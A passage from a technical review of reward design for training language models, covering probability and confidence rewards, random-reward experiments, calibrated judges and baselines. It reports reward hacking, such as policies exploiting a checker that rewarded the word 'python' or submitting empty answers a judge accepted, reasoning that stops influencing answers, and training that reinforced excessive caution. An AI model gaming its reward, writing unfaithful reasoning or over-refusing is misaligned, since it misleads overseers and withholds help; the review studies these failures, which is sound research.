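The VeriFree reward did not improve proofs, as expected, because multiplying the probabilities of a long proof's tokens gives a number close to zero. Results with the log-probability reward matched those of supervised fine-tuning almost to the second decimal, and the models stopped reasoning. Qwen wrote almost nothing before its proofs except the formatting tags, which take up five tokens.

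The update has two effects, which help explain the match with supervised fine-tuning. It makes the policy more likely to write reasoning that favours the reference answer, and it trains the policy directly to write that answer after whatever reasoning it has produced. The second effect is supervised fine-tuning, and it is the only one left once the policy stops writing reasoning.

It is still partly unclear why the reasoning disappeared. The team generated 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and found that, for a given problem, the untrained model usually gave the reference answer a higher log-probability after shorter reasoning, so early training rewarded short reasoning. The reasoning later recovered on the short-answer math problems but never on long answers. A penalty for short reasoning, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, kept the reasoning long but made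 the reference answer less probable. When the team first trained Llama to reason before writing proofs, the traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the researchers who introduced JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, with roughly ten times as much training.

Perplexity can't show whether the models' proofs got better. In all four columns of the first table, supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the perplexity of the reference answer, but the model solved slightly fewer short-answer problems than before training. With Llama on MATH, perplexity fell from 67 to 2.6 while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. If these had been proofs with no checker, the developer would have seen only the improvement in perplexity.

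A long reference answer contains much more than the decision. Suppose a doctor's recorded advice has 40 tokens, and only one of them distinguishes "refer" from "treat". If training raises the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9, the mean token probability rises by 0.02. If training instead raises the other 39 tokens from 0.60 to 0.63, because the model has picked up the doctor's phrasing, the mean rises by 0.029. A reward based on the mean therefore increases more when the model learns the style than when it reverses the decision. With a log-probability reward, the decision adds more than the style (2.2 against 1.9), but in a longer letter the style would again add more. A model that has learned the reference may also assign low probability to a correct proof that takes another route, or to sound advice in other words.

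A lower perplexity shows that the model better predicts what the people who wrote the references would write. That is useful if they were good at the task and the developer wants the model to imitate them. But it gives little evidence of whether the model chooses better when its choices differ from theirs.

### Long reasoning weakens the reward

Long reasoning causes a different problem from long answers. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 128 questions from each of the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond and had the base model Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each question. They computed the probability of the reference answer after each reasoning trace. Among short traces, this probability differed visibly between those that ended in a right answer and those that ended in a wrong one. As traces grew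 longer, the difference shrank, and the rewards within each group of eight responses also became more alike.

GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards in a group, and it magnifies even trivial differences, so eight nearly equal rewards can push the policy in an arbitrary direction.

Kao and colleagues explain the effect by writing the log-probability of the reference after some reasoning as the log-probability of the reasoning and the reference together, minus that of the reasoning alone. Earlier work found that in long generated texts, the log-probability per token settles near an average regardless of content. If both terms lie close to their averages, their difference will be about the same for any two reasoning traces of similar length, whatever their content.

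The proof requires the average uncertainty per token to eventually stop rising, which earlier measurements support. It also requires the remaining deviations from the average to become equal across traces, which the team assumes without proving. This is a substantial assumption because a deviation that is negligible per token can add up over a thousand tokens, and the reward depends on the totals.

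The team compared traces of different lengths mostly across questions and did not vary the length of the reasoning on the same question. Long traces tend to come from hard questions, on which rewards might be uninformative at any length, so difficulty rather than length might explain the result. The responses also stopped at 1,536 tokens, so the result for much longer reasoning is an extrapolation.

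The proposed remedy, RLCPR, skips questions on which the model is very uncertain before it reasons. It also penalizes longer traces when a group's reasoning is long and its rewards are nearly equal. Average accuracy on RLPR's seven benchmarks rose from 56.2% with RLPR to 58.0%, and after 320 training steps the model had generated 62% fewer tokens. On the graduate-level questions in GPQA-Diamond, however, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. Kao and colleagues suggest that favouring easier questions and shorter traces may have given the model less practice at hard problems. The penalty restores a training signal when rewards are nearly equal, but it favours brevity, which may be unrelated to correctness.

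### Does the rewarded reasoning affect the answer?

All these methods treat a trace as good if a confident right answer follows it, even though that answer may have been just as likely before the trace began. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by stopping each trace after its first token, then its second, and so on. Each time, they forced the model to answer and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full trace. If the answer is just as likely after three tokens as after three hundred, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to it.

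Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers, so their results bear on probability rewards only by analogy. During training, the reasoning came to influence the answer less on 19 tasks, and it ended up with almost no influence on 18. The researchers also removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to infer the answer from what remained, with the question either hidden or visible. On 17 tasks, its guesses under the two conditions matched less often after training.

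Yu and colleagues also trained new copies of the model to answer immediately, to test whether it needed the reasoning at all. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence and gave GPT-4o mini little useful information, these copies scored about five points higher on average. On the remaining tasks, reasoning raised scores by 18 points.

Accuracy can improve even as the written reasoning stops reflecting what produced the recommendation. This doesn't harm a clinic that only follows the advice, but it may mislead a doctor who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the advice.

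The effect seems avoidable. On eight tasks where the reasoning had almost no influence, the team first fine-tuned the model on worked explanations from a stronger model. After 2 or 8 explanations, the reasoning gained some influence during reinforcement learning, and after 64 or 512 it gained much more. Adding a reward for that influence also increased it, without lowering accuracy.

*RLPR* contains a partial safeguard. It computes the probability of the reference with no reasoning, subtracts this from the reward, and clips the result to between 0 and 1, with the aim of rewarding only what the reasoning adds. In GRPO, however, subtracting the same number from every reward in a group leaves every advantage unchanged. Only the clipping has an effect, by giving zero to every trace that made the reference less likely than it was with no reasoning, no matter how much less likely.

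### Rewards from confidence alone

Other methods drop the reference answer as well. Some reward low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on few options. Raising the probability of a favoured treatment from 0.65 to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.65 to 0.20, whether or not the treatment is right. Self-certainty rewards are similar and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread. Still other methods reward agreement among the model's own samples.

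Such rewards are appealing because they need only prompts. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that creative writing, open questions and long interactions with software often have several good outcomes and no exact check, while human evaluation grows more expensive as the work gets longer and harder. If a model has been trained on much more than it can reliably produce, its own certainty might help identify its better answers. They also warn that feedback becomes more prone to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

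*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for calibration. In its method, RLSF, a frozen copy of the model writes ten responses to each question, each beginning with a different likely first token. RLSF ranks the responses by confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token, averaged over the final answer. A reward model is trained on these rankings and then used to guide reinforcement learning. The team argues that confident answers tend to follow explicit reasoning, so rewarding confidence should encourage reasoning.

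The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percentage points. The middle column shows the results of picking the most confident of the original model's ten responses, with no training.

| Model and test | Original model | Most confident of ten | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith (arithmetic) | 79.4 / 20.8 | 77.8 / 22.2 | 78.1 / 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K (school math) | 53.7 / 42.9 | 58.5 / 41.5 | 58.6 / 41.9 |
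| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1 / 7.4 | 99.0 / 4.1 | 98.8 / 7.8 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6 / 12.2 | 89.2 / 10.9 | 88.1 / 12.5 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy (school science) | 97.0 / 16.1 | 96.3 / 3.0 | 97.0 / 5.1 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 / 25.1 | 58.9 / 23.1 | 61.1 / 19.6 |

RLSF raised accuracy by 2.6 to 6.7 points on three of the six tests and changed it little on the others. It clearly beat picking the most confident of ten responses only on CommonsenseQA, although after training it needs just one response per question. Van Niekerk and colleagues say that calibration improved on every task, but Gemma 2's expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly on both arithmetic tests.

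The calibration figures also mean different things in different rows. On GSM8K, the ECE of both trained models is almost the same as their error rate, as happens when a model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1. A clinic could not use such probabilities to decide which cases to refer. On ARC Easy, the original Gemma was right 97% of the time, so over-confidence can explain at most 3 of its 16 points of calibration error. It was mainly under-confident, so raising its confidence improved its calibration.

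A simpler variant of the training algorithm, which trained directly on the rankings without a reward model, raised Phi-2's ECE from 25 to 31 and cut Qwen's accuracy on MultiArith to 72%.

Rewarding agreement among samples can also produce large gains. *RLPR* tested a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with TTRL, which treats the majority answer as if it were the label. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 63% to 82%, above RLPR's 78%, but it had practised on those questions, though without seeing their answers. Its accuracy also rose on the other six benchmarks, including from 6.5% to 15.8% on a math competition, so some of the benefit carried over.

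Such gains may not last, since He and colleagues' training runs eventually collapsed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues reviewed earlier work and conclude that models trained on internal rewards tend to end up exploiting the reward or losing diversity. They also conclude that internal rewards usually can't surpass rewards for correct answers unless the model already covers the right answers well. RLSF may be less prone to collapse because it takes its rankings from a frozen model, so the policy's growing confidence doesn't directly affect its own reward.

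Confidence rewards are proposed for tasks without an answer key, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and other tests that have one. In one exception, van Niekerk and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on XSTest, a set of safety-test prompts with no single right answer. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's responses in 63% of comparisons, but the team lists the result among the method's limitations because training had reinforced the original model's excessive caution. Training could likewise reinforce a clinic model's tendency to refer too many patients, even if a judge preferred the trained model's responses.

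## Experiments that change only the reward

Researchers can find out whether a judge's scores caused an improvement by training several copies of one model with different rewards but the same data, algorithm and number of steps. They then test all the copies on the same questions, without using the judge. Researchers call each copy an arm, as in a medical trial.

| Arm | What the policy learns from | What the comparison tests |
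|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | Whether the model improved at all |
| Random reward | A coin toss for each answer | Whether training helps even when the reward carries no information |
| Ordinary judge on the same backbone | Scores from the same underlying model, read in the usual way | Whether a new judging method adds anything to the judge's size and knowledge |
| Answer key | A match with the reference answer | How close the judge comes to correct labels |
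| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers written by the judge's model | Whether the policy needs scores at all, or could simply copy the judge |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a measure that places judges, answer keys and coin tosses on one scale. If a judge accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, right answers earn on average

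J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

more than wrong ones. A perfect answer key has J = 1. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. A coin toss has J = 0, and if the policy learns at a speed proportional to J, as theory predicts when errors are random, it should learn nothing from a coin toss.

None of the experiments described below had all five arms.

### Letting the judge write the answers

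Developers trained many open models in two steps, first fine-tuning them on answers from GPT-3.5, then training them on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the second step helped only because it brought in a better model. To test this, they had GPT-4 write the fine-tuning answers as well.

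The researchers trained several families of base model, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. In the feedback arm, each model first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the other 90%, and the researchers trained the model on GPT-4's choices using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In the imitation arm, each model learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 also evaluated the models by comparing their answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

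Feedback from GPT-4 gave most models a substantially higher win rate than imitating GPT-3.5, in some cases by over 10 points. Only the smallest Llama model gained little. But every model that imitated GPT-4 did at least as well as the feedback-trained version. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first 10% of prompts, its feedback on the rest added little or nothing. The results were similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

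GPT-4 supplied the preferences and graded the test with the same instructions, which gave feedback an advantage. But GPT-4 may rate answers more highly when they resemble its own, which would favour the models trained by imitation. The win rates measure how GPT-4 rated the answers, not how useful they were.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers gives a better policy than learning from 500,000 labelled pairs of the policy's own answers. This is because feedback can only reinforce what the policy writes, and the policy rarely writes answers as good as the teacher's. Learning from feedback could work better than imitation if some of the policy's answers were better than the teacher's. Feedback should therefore help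 most when the judge can recognize better answers than it can write.

The model being trained also mattered more than the model that wrote the answers. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on preferences between its own answers and 68.5% after training on preferences between Llama's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

The team warns against extending these results to human feedback. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, but a language model may need more computation to compare them because it has to read both.

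### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer raised it by 27.1 points, rewarding agreement with wrong labels by 24.1, and rewarding only the answer's format by 13.8. Without a random-reward arm for comparison, a developer who tested a worthless judge on this model could have credited the judge with a gain of more than 20 points.

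The team attributes the gains to habits the model already had. When solving problems, it often writes Python-like code without running it, and its answers tend to be more accurate when they include such code. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clipping rule. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example in which one update can change a token's probability by at most 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both can restrict random changes. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability. Only the lower limit has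 any effect, so the token's probability tends to rise. In a note on the dispute, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues show a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while the older algorithm REINFORCE did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the clipping correction was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped update. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random updates largely cancel out over many steps while a small bias can accumulate.

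#### Memorized problems

Wu and colleagues propose instead that the model had seen the test during its original training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none correctly.

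The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, while random rewards produced at best small, unstable gains and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which examines the model's layers to find the cause, also attributes the gains to memorization. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were long calculations with decimal answers, and the correct reward depended on how close the model's answer came.

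Chen and colleagues found that random rewards improved a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, but not the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test, MATH-500. They take this as evidence that memorization doesn't explain the gains. However, they acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. The results therefore suggest that training on the test isn't enough to produce gains from random rewards, but it may still be necessary.

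Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. In a group of 16 answers, the training signal lost to random rewards averages 4 units when 8 answers are right, and 1.75 when 14 are right. In both cases, though, the loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. The calculation can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve.

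A later paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), trained a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OLMo-2 with random rewards on sequences of random tokens, so the model had no real problems to practise on. When the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Apparently, some models can already do the task, and almost any training that makes them attempt it raises their score.

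#### Weak starting points

Part of the effect may also come from testing the untrained model badly. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which wraps a question in the format of a conversation, sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen's base models. Much of the gain from training only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the accuracy it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most understated the untrained models' accuracy. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly.

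In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with an irrelevant one raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards did. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that trained models often get more compute in tests than the models they are compared with, and that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. Comparing a trained model with the untrained one is therefore fair only if each gets its best prompt and both get the same amount of compute.

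Because the effect varies so much between models, developers need to run the random-reward arm on the model they are training. Random reward carries no information, so a judge could easily beat it and still teach the policy nothing beyond its own most common answers. Rewarding those answers can itself produce large gains. In Shao's experiment, rewarding the model's majority vote gained 27.1 points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels. An arm that rewards the majority vote would test whether the judge adds anything beyond that.

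### A calibrated judge and four controls

Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment is the most complete test of a reference-free judge among those described here. It includes every arm in the opening table except supervised fine-tuning. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The judge is a Qwen model of about 27 billion parameters with an added output layer, trained to give probabilities for named options, here "correct" and "incorrect". The judge is run with the options in both orders, and the results are averaged to reduce bias from the order.

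The ordinary judge uses the same underlying model, prompt, averaging and calibration procedure, but takes its estimate from the probabilities the model gives to its next token. Each arm ran for 100 steps, with 32 math problems per step and eight answers per problem. Before running the experiments, Agnihotri and Kapoor wrote down six hypotheses and the results that would count against them.

The table shows accuracy in percent. AIME is a harder math competition with 30 problems a year.

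| Reward | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@4 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 85.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 85.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 | 88.4 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 88.4 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 89.2 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

On MATH-500, training with the calibrated judge scored 4.0 points higher than training with random reward, with a 95% interval from 2.05 to 6.05. This is good evidence that the judge's scores caused most of the improvement. Training with random reward scored only 0.65 points higher than no training, which chance could easily explain. Training with the calibrated judge scored 0.1 points lower than training with the answer key, but the interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to 1.50, so the judge could plausibly be more than a point worse or better.

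The benefit of the new judging method is less clear. The new judge led the ordinary one by 1.3 points, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which trains the better policy. The experiment also doesn't test whether calibration helped, because both judges went through the same calibration procedure. Testing that would require an arm with the same judge and uncalibrated scores.

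The gain from training with the calibrated judge was larger on harder problems. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on the three easiest of MATH-500's five levels and by 6.9 points on the hardest, from 44.8% to 51.7%. Training with the answer key produced a similar pattern. The policies trained with these two rewards also wrote longer answers, averaging about 1,050 tokens compared with 837 before training, while those trained with random rewards or the ordinary judge stayed near 860. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer reasoning, which requires more computation from the user.

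Agnihotri and Kapoor take the rise in pass@4 as evidence that the policy learned to solve new problems, though researchers disagree about what pass@k can show.

#### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers, but the policy's answers keep changing during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run was correct, but did not use this in the reward. The calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary judge. Both judges' probabilities were too low on average. The calibrated judge's mean score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true share of correct answers throughout training, and the ordinary judge's was 9 to 13 points below.

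If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the judge's scores would have risen above the true share, but this didn't happen in 100 steps. With longer training, the policy might still find weaknesses in the judge.

#### Problems the policy usually fails

The judge did worse on hard problems. For 1,758 of the training problems, the untrained policy had solved at most three of eight attempts. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained new copies on these problems alone for 50 steps. They also changed the reference-free reward to give partial credit for sound steps before the first error:

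reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress.

Here r is the judged probability that the final answer is correct, and progress is the estimated share of steps before the first error. An answer with r = 0.2 and its first error halfway through earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The reference-free policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained on the answer key and 72.2% for the model without this training. Adding the judge's partial credit to the answer key gave 75.7%. The reference-free policy's gain of 1.9 points has an interval from 0.2 to 3.8, but this experiment had no random-reward arm, so it provides weaker evidence that the reward caused the gain. Pass@4 did not rise.

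The judge gave these answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Including partial credit, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. The judge was probably over-confident because 36% of the answers in its calibration data were correct. In the main run, where most answers were correct, its probabilities were too low. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating it on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but haven't yet tested this.

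#### How far the result reaches

Both experiments used one small policy and only math problems. The judge is about 15 times larger than the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself, so the experiment may mainly show that a strong model can teach a weak one. Gupta and Joshi describe a reference-free judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A judge that works well for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy may therefore fail with a policy closer to its own ability.

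The missing supervised fine-tuning arm matters for the same reason. The policy might have gained just as much from imitating solutions written by the 27-billion-parameter model, as Sharma and colleagues found with GPT-4. Testing this would help a developer decide how to use the judge, but it wouldn't change the finding that the scores contain useful information.

Agnihotri and Kapoor removed training problems that matched test problems, but couldn't remove test problems from Qwen's original training data. Random reward produced only a small gain, which makes it less likely that training alone brought out memorized answers, though an informative reward might still do so. Both work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be especially useful.

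### How much one run can show

Intervals like those above depend on pairing results by problem. Some problems are much harder than others, and comparing two models on the same problems removes this source of variation.

Testing both models on the same problems reduces the uncertainty in the rise in pass@4 from 85.2% to 88.4%. With two separate sets of 500 problems, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 3.2 ± 4.2 points, which includes zero. On the same 500 problems, the model trained with the calibrated judge solved 31 that the untrained model had failed in all four attempts, and failed 15 that the untrained model had solved. The uncertainty comes mainly from these 46 problems, so the interval narrows to about 3.2 ± 2.6 points. The policy trained with random reward gained 25 problems and lost 22, so many individual problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

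Agnihotri and Kapoor used a bootstrap for the difference in pass@1 between the two models. They drew 500 problems at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculated the mean difference. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the differences.

Testing the same model again can also change the result. After 50 training steps, the policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 73.90% in one evaluation and 74.85% in another. The policy trained with the ordinary judge scored 74.8% after the same number of steps, so it led by almost a point in the first comparison and was about level in the second. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore treat differences of one or two points as unresolved unless the paired interval excludes zero.

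Even a narrow paired interval applies only to the two models tested. Training involves random choices, such as which answers the policy samples, and a different random seed (the number that fixes those choices) could produce a different model. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each arm once, so the true variation between runs is unknown. If repeated runs of each arm had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs would vary by about ±2.8 points, and the difference between three-run averages by about ±1.6. The 4.0-point lead over random reward would be larger than either range, but the 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge would fall within both.

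Results can vary greatly between random seeds. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a model on math problems with ten seeds and a judge that accepted or rejected each answer. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. A team that ran only one seed would have had an even chance of missing the problem, and a team that ran three would have had about a one in eight chance.

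### Why benchmarks for judges predict training poorly

Reward benchmarks test a judge on answers with known labels, often by measuring how frequently it prefers the better of two answers. Choosing a judge this way would take much less compute than training a model with each candidate. But Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work showing that this accuracy is a poor predictor of training results, and their own experiment helps explain why.

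On a benchmark of other models' answers in five subjects, the calibrated judge ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the ordinary judge. On the policies' own answers during training, the figures were 96% and 94%. The gap was much smaller during training partly because the problems were all mathematical, and the remaining advantage produced no clear difference between the trained policies.

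GRPO compares only answers to the same problem, so a judge's ability to tell easier problems from harder ones also doesn't help. In 57% of the groups in the main run, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so being better at telling right from wrong could make little difference. In the remaining groups, the calibrated judge was correct more often than the ordinary judge. When only one of the eight answers was right, the calibrated judge ranked it highest 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge.

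The distance between scores matters too. Suppose one judge gives right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.1, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both would get full marks on a benchmark that checks only which answer in each pair scores higher. But in the variant of GRPO that Agnihotri and Kapoor use, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the reward signal from the first judge is 40 times larger.

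Two judges with the same error rate can also have very different effects, depending on whether the policy can exploit their errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The faulty checker would have received an excellent score on a benchmark whose answers rarely contained that word.

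## Comparison with what the untrained model could already do

A controlled training run can show that a judge's scores caused an improvement, but not whether a user could have got the same improvement by asking the untrained model the same question many times and taking its most common answer. Training can produce such a gain through sharpening alone, which means making the model more likely to give the answers it already gave most often. A fairer comparison gives the untrained model many attempts and lets it abstain when its answers disagree.

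### The own-vote baseline

The comparison has four steps:

1. Ask the untrained model each question many times, for example 32, and group the matching answers.
2. Take the most frequent answer and count how many samples agree with it.
3. Find the share of questions on which the trained model abstains. Let the untrained model abstain on the same share, starting with the questions where the fewest samples agree.
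4. Score both models in the same way.

Matching the abstention rate matters because a model can look much better just by skipping hard cases. Suppose the clinic scores 1 for a right treatment, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for a referral. The untrained model treats all 1,000 patients and is right for 750, so it scores 750. The trained model refers 300 patients and is right for 630 of the other 700, so it scores 780, and its accuracy among treated patients rises from 75% to 90%. But if the untrained model took a vote among its samples and referred the 300 patients on whom they agreed least, it might be right for 625 of the rest and score 775. The trained model's lead would then shrink from 30 points to 5.

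### What 814 training runs added

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used this baseline in a study of 814 training runs. The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering scored higher on average only when the model was right more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions from one of three datasets (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open), and the test used about 750 others.

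The graders included an answer key, a Qwen judge that saw the reference answer, and six judges that did not see it: five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the final test, Yue and Vance counted an answer as right if either the answer key or a separate check by Sonnet accepted it. Human annotators agreed with these verdicts on 93% of a sample.

With the answer key as grader, training raised Qwen's score on PopQA from 65.3 to 71.4 out of 100 and Llama's from 80.7 to 83.7, so it worked by the usual comparison. But the untrained Qwen scored 1.2 points higher than the trained one when it answered by vote. The table shows the average differences from the vote, in points, across the combinations of model and dataset.

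| Trained with | Wrong answers turned right | Right answers turned wrong | Choice of questions to skip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +1.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Judge shown the reference | +1.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| The model's own vote | +0.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

The totals include a small contribution from questions the untrained model left unanswered. The 95% interval for the answer key runs from −1.4 to −0.2. The intervals for Sonnet and the judge with the reference both include zero.

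The runs in the last row rewarded only agreement among the untrained model's own samples, so they provide a baseline for how much the graders' knowledge contributed. Some wrong answers still became right in these runs, and a slightly larger number of right answers became wrong. Training apparently switches the model between answers it was already undecided about. Compared with this baseline, the changed answers improved by 0.4 points with the answer key, 0.8 with Sonnet and 1.2 with the judge that had the reference. A grader's knowledge therefore added about one correct answer per hundred new questions.

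Knowledge could have helped most with confident errors, which a vote can't detect because the samples agree. Among wrong answers on which at least 20 of the 32 samples agreed, models trained with the answer key skipped 45%, compared with 26% under the vote rule. But they also skipped 22% of the equally confident right answers, compared with 16% under the rule. Confident right answers were about six times as common as confident errors, so for every 100 confident errors, the models skipped 19 more errors than the rule did and about 36 more right answers. Better choices were possible, since Qwen would have scored 79.2 points on PopQA with a perfect choice of what to skip, compared with 73.5 under the best version of the vote.

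"I don't know" hides what the model would otherwise have said, so Yue and Vance also blocked those words and forced an answer to every question. They found that training had barely changed what the models could answer, although it had changed when they answered. Excluding five runs that had ended up refusing almost everything, models trained with the three informed graders were within half a percentage point of the untrained model's accuracy. On the questions that answer-key models had refused, their forced answers were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the untrained model.

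Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that no grader is present when the model answers a new question. They tested this with a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions were ones the grader rewarded. On new questions the share was 35–36%, as expected by chance, so the models had memorized the rewarded errors for individual training questions.

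In one exception to the pattern, Llama beat the vote by up to 5.3 points on NQ-open after training with a judge based on OLMo. It began to answer in full sentences and got right about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. The training taught it a way of answering that applied to any question, which can help even if the judge is poor at recognizing correct answers.

The study's training method also limits how broadly its conclusions apply. A penalty kept the models close to their starting point, and without it, 22% to 94% of their answers to new questions changed. In two Llama runs with no penalty and a lenient judge, accuracy fell by half.

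### How eleven rejected answers cost a whole category

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the reference-free Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and models trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers. This taught the models to abstain, but Llama then abstained on almost every question in a category it had been good at.

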